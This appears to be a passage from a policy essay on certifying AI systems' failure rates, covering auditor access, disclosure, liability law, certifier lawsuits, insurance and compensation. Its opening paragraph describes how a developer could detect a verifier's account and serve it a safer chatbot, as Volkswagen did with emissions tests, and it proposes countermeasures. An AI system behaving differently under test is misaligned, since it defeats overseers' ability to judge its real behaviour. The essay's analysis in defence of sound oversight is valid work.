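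Testing a chatbot on its developer's servers creates two more problems. The developer can read the test questions, so the verifier should use each set only once. The developer could also recognise the verifier's account and serve that account a safer version of the chatbot. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The verifier should likewise send some queries through ordinary customer accounts.

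Checking the certificate's premises also requires the developer's data and records. The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies access to the training and test data, and lets them run their own tests if they aren't satisfied with the provider's. They can demand the trained model only as a last resort. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluators in Anthropic's 2026 proposal would see an unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and publish their disagreements.

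The Illinois General Assembly's bill, as passed by the state Senate, gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, but lets the developer restrict their note-taking and forbid them to copy or remove anything. That may protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep the test log can't later prove what it contained. One compromise is for a third party to hold the full log. Another is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which a verifier can run tests without seeing the model's weights or revealing its questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such an enclave for evaluating AI.

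## What certificates change for the public and for liability

A verifier with legal access can repeat the X-ray test, but a patient or a journalist has to rely on what the developer and the testers publish. Levy and Perl want the bound and the reasons for it to go into a record that the people affected can contest. To judge the specimen certificate, outsiders would also need to know the exact procedure for sampling scans, how many earlier versions failed, how often the radiologists disagreed, and who chose and paid the testers. Once the program is in use, they need to know how many scans each version has read and how many misses have been found.

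None of this would let a competitor copy the program, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it. There are better reasons to withhold the test scans, because they are private medical records and a developer could train on them. Outsiders don't need them, since a repeat test should use new scans sampled the same way. To show that nobody swapped the scans afterwards, the testers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sample before the test. For a chatbot, the prompts that produced dangerous answers should also stay secret, because attackers could reuse them.

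California's SB 813 has a sensible rule on secrecy. The state-designated auditors (IVOs) must report each year on their methods, but they may redact trade secrets and security details, according to the bill text at CalMatters. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. However, the report need not include the results of any assessment, so the public could learn how an IVO tests systems without learning how any system performed.

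The right to repeat a test is also of little use to people who can't afford to do so. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes an investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator, into a security incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

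### How people read small numbers and labels

In 1978, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told one group of people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and another group that the chance over 50 years of driving was about 1 in 100. In the first group, 10% expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% in the second. The experiment measured intentions, not behaviour, but it suggests that the unit of exposure strongly affects how people react to a risk. A chatbot that fails once in a million queries may fail 365,000 times a year if it answers a billion queries a day, and its developer will naturally advertise the per-query rate.

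People can also misunderstand what a probability refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities in 2005 what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The correct answer is that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. Most people in New York chose this answer, but in the four European cities the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

Official approval creates false beliefs. In a 2011 experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, Schwartz and Woloshin found that 39% thought the FDA approved only extremely effective drugs, and 25% thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects. With a short explanation, 53% chose an older heartburn drug with a longer safety record over a newer one, compared with 34% without it.

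There is less evidence about labels for AI. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in 2023 and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI systems and willingness to use them. The systems were hypothetical, so the survey can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. For websites, Edelman reported in 2011 that those with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one. Dishonest sites had a lot to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out.

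A seal alone is therefore a bad way to publish a certificate. Hospitals should tell patients roughly how many misses to expect in a year with and without the program, and which patients the certificate doesn't cover. SB 813 requires the state to post a notice that its published criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few users will see it.

### When accidents refute a certificate

Suppose a certificate allows 1 failure in 10,000 uses, and the system fails at exactly that rate. In 100,000 uses it will have 10 failures on average, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. One accident, however terrible, therefore doesn't refute the certificate. The chance of k or more failures is

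1 − Σ e⁻¹⁰ 10ⁱ / i!, summing over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

If the true failure rate equals the bound, the chance of 16 or more failures in 100,000 uses is 4.9%, and the chance of 20 or more is 0.35%. If the true rate is below the bound, both chances are smaller. Twenty failures in 100,000 uses are therefore strong evidence that the system violates its bound.

When a certified bound is very strict, a single early accident can be strong evidence that the system does not meet it. If a system meets a bound of one failure in a billion uses, the chance of any failure in the first 100,000 uses is at most 1 in 10,000. The developer could still blame such a failure on bad luck, but an undiscovered fault would usually be a better explanation.

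A count of failures is of little use without the number of times the system was used, because a bound of 1 in 10,000 allows 20 failures in 200,000 uses. Missing reports can also hide a violation. If a system fails at twice the permitted rate and users report half of the failures, the regulator will receive about 10 reports per 100,000 uses, which matches the permitted rate. Since missing reports only lower the count, more confirmed failures than the bound allows count against a certificate even if reporting is patchy. A low count is reassuring only if someone has actively looked for failures.

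Reports should also give the time, the place, the software version and the likely cause, because the calculation assumes independent failures. If failures always came in groups of five, for instance because one faulty network connection spoiled five scans in a row, the bound would allow an average of two groups in 100,000 uses. Twenty failures would then be four groups, and the chance of four or more is 14%. Investigators also need to know whether the patient was inside the operating domain. A missed collapse in a bedridden patient would show that the hospital was using the program on patients it wasn't certified for, but it wouldn't refute the specimen certificate.

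Among 1,000 systems that all exactly meet this bound, three or four will have at least 20 failures in their first 100,000 uses by chance. A critic who searches a long record for the worst stretch will find many more such systems. The regulator should therefore fix the counting period and the alarm level in advance, or use a sequential test, and treat an alarm as a reason to restrict the system while someone investigates.

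Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. It doesn't require them to report how often people used the system, so regulators could not calculate a failure rate from these reports alone.

### SB 813 and the certificate as a defence

As amended in March 2025, SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI systems, and certification would have been a nearly complete defence against claims for injury or property damage. The legislature weakened this protection in stages.

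| Version | Effect of certification in court | What an injured patient would need |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Proof of intent |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care | Evidence that it did not |
| Enacted September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case | The same proof as in any other claim |

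The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that the original defence protected buyers of a certified system as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

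Senator McNerney then agreed to a presumption that protected only developers and could be overcome by contrary evidence. Later versions dropped the presumption. The enacted clause refers only to the fact that an audit took place, so a court would still have to ask what the auditor found. The clause probably changes little because, as the Consumer Attorneys of California had told the committee, courts could already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards.

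The main argument for legal protection is that it rewards developers for accepting scrutiny. Certification under SB 813 is voluntary, and some developers won't pay for it if it brings them nothing. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that the March 2025 version could make certification a strategic asset. Academics and civil society experts who supported that version hoped legal clarity would encourage safety and wider use of AI. Another argument is that a jury may judge unfairly in hindsight, because it sees the one patient the program failed and none of the thousands it helped.

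The committee objected that developers with immunity would do only the minimum needed for their certificate. Buyers would have a reason not to look for dangers, since ignorance would protect them from a charge of intentional harm. Certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. Immunity would also leave injured people to bear the losses caused by other people's carelessness.

If a certificate gives immunity from liability, the developer loses an incentive to make its program safer than the bound requires. A program that misses 0.9 collapsed lungs per 1,000 scans will miss 45 a year in a hospital that reads 50,000. If the developer must pay £20,000 for each miss, it pays £900,000 a year, and cutting the rate to 0.09 would save it £810,000. With immunity, the same improvement would save it nothing, because both rates meet the bound.

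The enacted rule is better than either of the earlier ones. If a legislature offers a presumption, it should limit it to the claim the certificate makes. The specimen certificate could support an argument that the program's overall miss rate was acceptable, but it does not cover delays in reading urgent scans or a weakness the developer discovered after the test and ignored. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment schemes could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

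### European product liability

In the EU, regulators must presume that a system that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This presumption of conformity makes it easier for the provider to sell the system across Europe, but it doesn't decide whether an injured person is owed compensation.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts take safety rules into account when deciding whether a product was defective. If it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective, but compliance does not create a presumption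 that it was safe.

Developers have a defence if the defect results from obeying a legal requirement. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists the same defence in existing French law. A safety bound would rarely support this defence, because a law that allows one missed collapse per 1,000 scans doesn't require the program to miss any.

A certificate can weaken its holder's defence in court. Under the directive, developers can usually escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product was sold. Chambers reports that in 2023 a French court denied the equivalent defence to the maker of a diabetes drug because the company had known about the defect. A developer would similarly struggle to argue that missed collapses were undiscoverable if its own certificate recorded four of them.

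Courts have treated failure rates as evidence of a defect. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a series with a potential defect, even without proof that the individual device was faulty. In 2018, an English court dismissed claims over metal hip implants after finding no proof that they failed abnormally often compared with other hips. A patient who could show that the X-ray program misses 3 collapses per 1,000 scans, above its certified limit of 1, would have a good argument that it was defective. The directive lets courts order developers to hand over relevant evidence, such as test logs, while protecting trade secrets. If a developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.

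The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover discrimination or lost income without such harm, so someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program would have to rely on other laws.

### Suing the certifier

The new directive does not make certification bodies liable, so an injured person can sue them only under national law. The main cases concern TÜV Rheinland, which certified the quality system of PIP, the maker of fraudulent breast implants. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, patients sued the certifier largely because PIP had too little liability insurance.

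Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 in a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that a notified body's work on medical devices is meant to protect the people who use them. A notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but if it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court left the conditions under which patients can claim damages to national law. It also held that a duty to carry liability insurance doesn't by itself give patients a right to sue.

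German law allows such claims in principle. A health insurer that had paid for operations on 26 women sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that patients could not rely on TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP, but could sue TÜV Rheinland for breaking a law designed to protect them. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to decide the facts.

The French courts went further. An appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that TÜV had neglected its duties. PIP had made about 20,000 implants in 2004 without buying any of the approved silicone gel, and TÜV's auditors missed this when they checked the purchasing department. But the court overturned the damages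 because the lower court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began, and it sent that part of the case to Lyon.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that criminal courts found the certifier to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its job was to check procedures, not finished products. But Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two further French rulings from 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections the circumstances called for.

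In the 2023 case, TÜV argued that it had no reason for suspicion because about 0.04% of PIP's implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, an average rate for the industry. The Cour de cassation didn't need to rule on this argument, because the missing gel was warning enough. A certifier of probabilistic bounds should therefore act on other evidence, such as a discovery that the developer trained on the test scans, even if the system's failure rate is reassuring. If the certifier learns of 20 failures where it expected at most 10, it will find it hard to argue that it had no warning.

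### What insurers could do with a rate

An insurer can estimate a year's losses as

uses per year × failure rate × average cost of a failure.

If a hospital reads 50,000 scans a year and each miss costs £20,000, its expected annual claims are £400,000 at the observed rate of 0.4 misses per 1,000 scans and £920,000 at the certified upper limit of 0.92. A cautious insurer would charge closer to £920,000 until it had seen more claims. A larger test could lower the certified limit, and the saving on the premium could cover the cost of the test. An insurer that pays for every miss also has a strong reason to check the certificate, while an auditor chosen by the developer may not.

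Insurers have to consider how many claims could arrive at once, as well as their average cost. If one program reads scans in 500 hospitals, a single bad update can produce claims from all of them at the same time. A failure rate per scan doesn't show how large that combined loss could be. In 2025, several big American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from ordinary business policies.

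Some insurers use measured performance. Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI that performs worse than promised, and its own specialists assess the system first. In 2025, Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for AI malfunctions. The company behind AIUC-1 sells insurance alongside its certificate. But there seems to be no public example of an insurer basing a premium on an independently certified safety bound.

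Insurers may prefer claims data to a certificate where they have enough of it. Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with those of human drivers and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. A certificate would be most useful for new products that have no claims record.

### Harm within the permitted rate

The X-ray program could meet its bound and still miss a patient's collapsed lung, even though nobody was careless. Levy and Perl expect that a certified rate may become a legal benchmark, but they leave it to others to work out how it would affect liability.

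One view is that the patient is owed nothing. The law of negligence normally compensates people for someone else's carelessness, and here there was none. If the program also misses fewer collapses than radiologists would, using it made every patient safer. However, a radiologist might have caught the collapse that the program missed. Patients also rarely choose which program reads their scans, so it is hard to say they accepted the risk.

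The opposite view is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the injuries it causes, even when the activity is lawful and worthwhile. On this view, a regulator that sets δ permits use of the system but has no authority to waive the patient's claim to compensation.

A compensation fund would avoid arguments about fault. The United States approves and recommends vaccines although they injure a few people, and it compensates those people from a fund paid for by a small tax on each dose. At 0.4 misses per 1,000 scans and £20,000 per miss, a similar fund for the X-ray program would cost £8 per scan before administrative costs. If faster sorting is worth only £5 per scan, as in the earlier example, the hospital could not afford to use the program and compensate patients for every miss. That would be a reason to demand a lower failure rate rather than leave patients to bear the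 cost.

Compensating people for serious injuries regardless of fault is fairest, because the authority accepted those injuries in advance on everyone's behalf. A court considering punishment should still take into account whether the developer met its bound and what the developer did after it learned of the failures.
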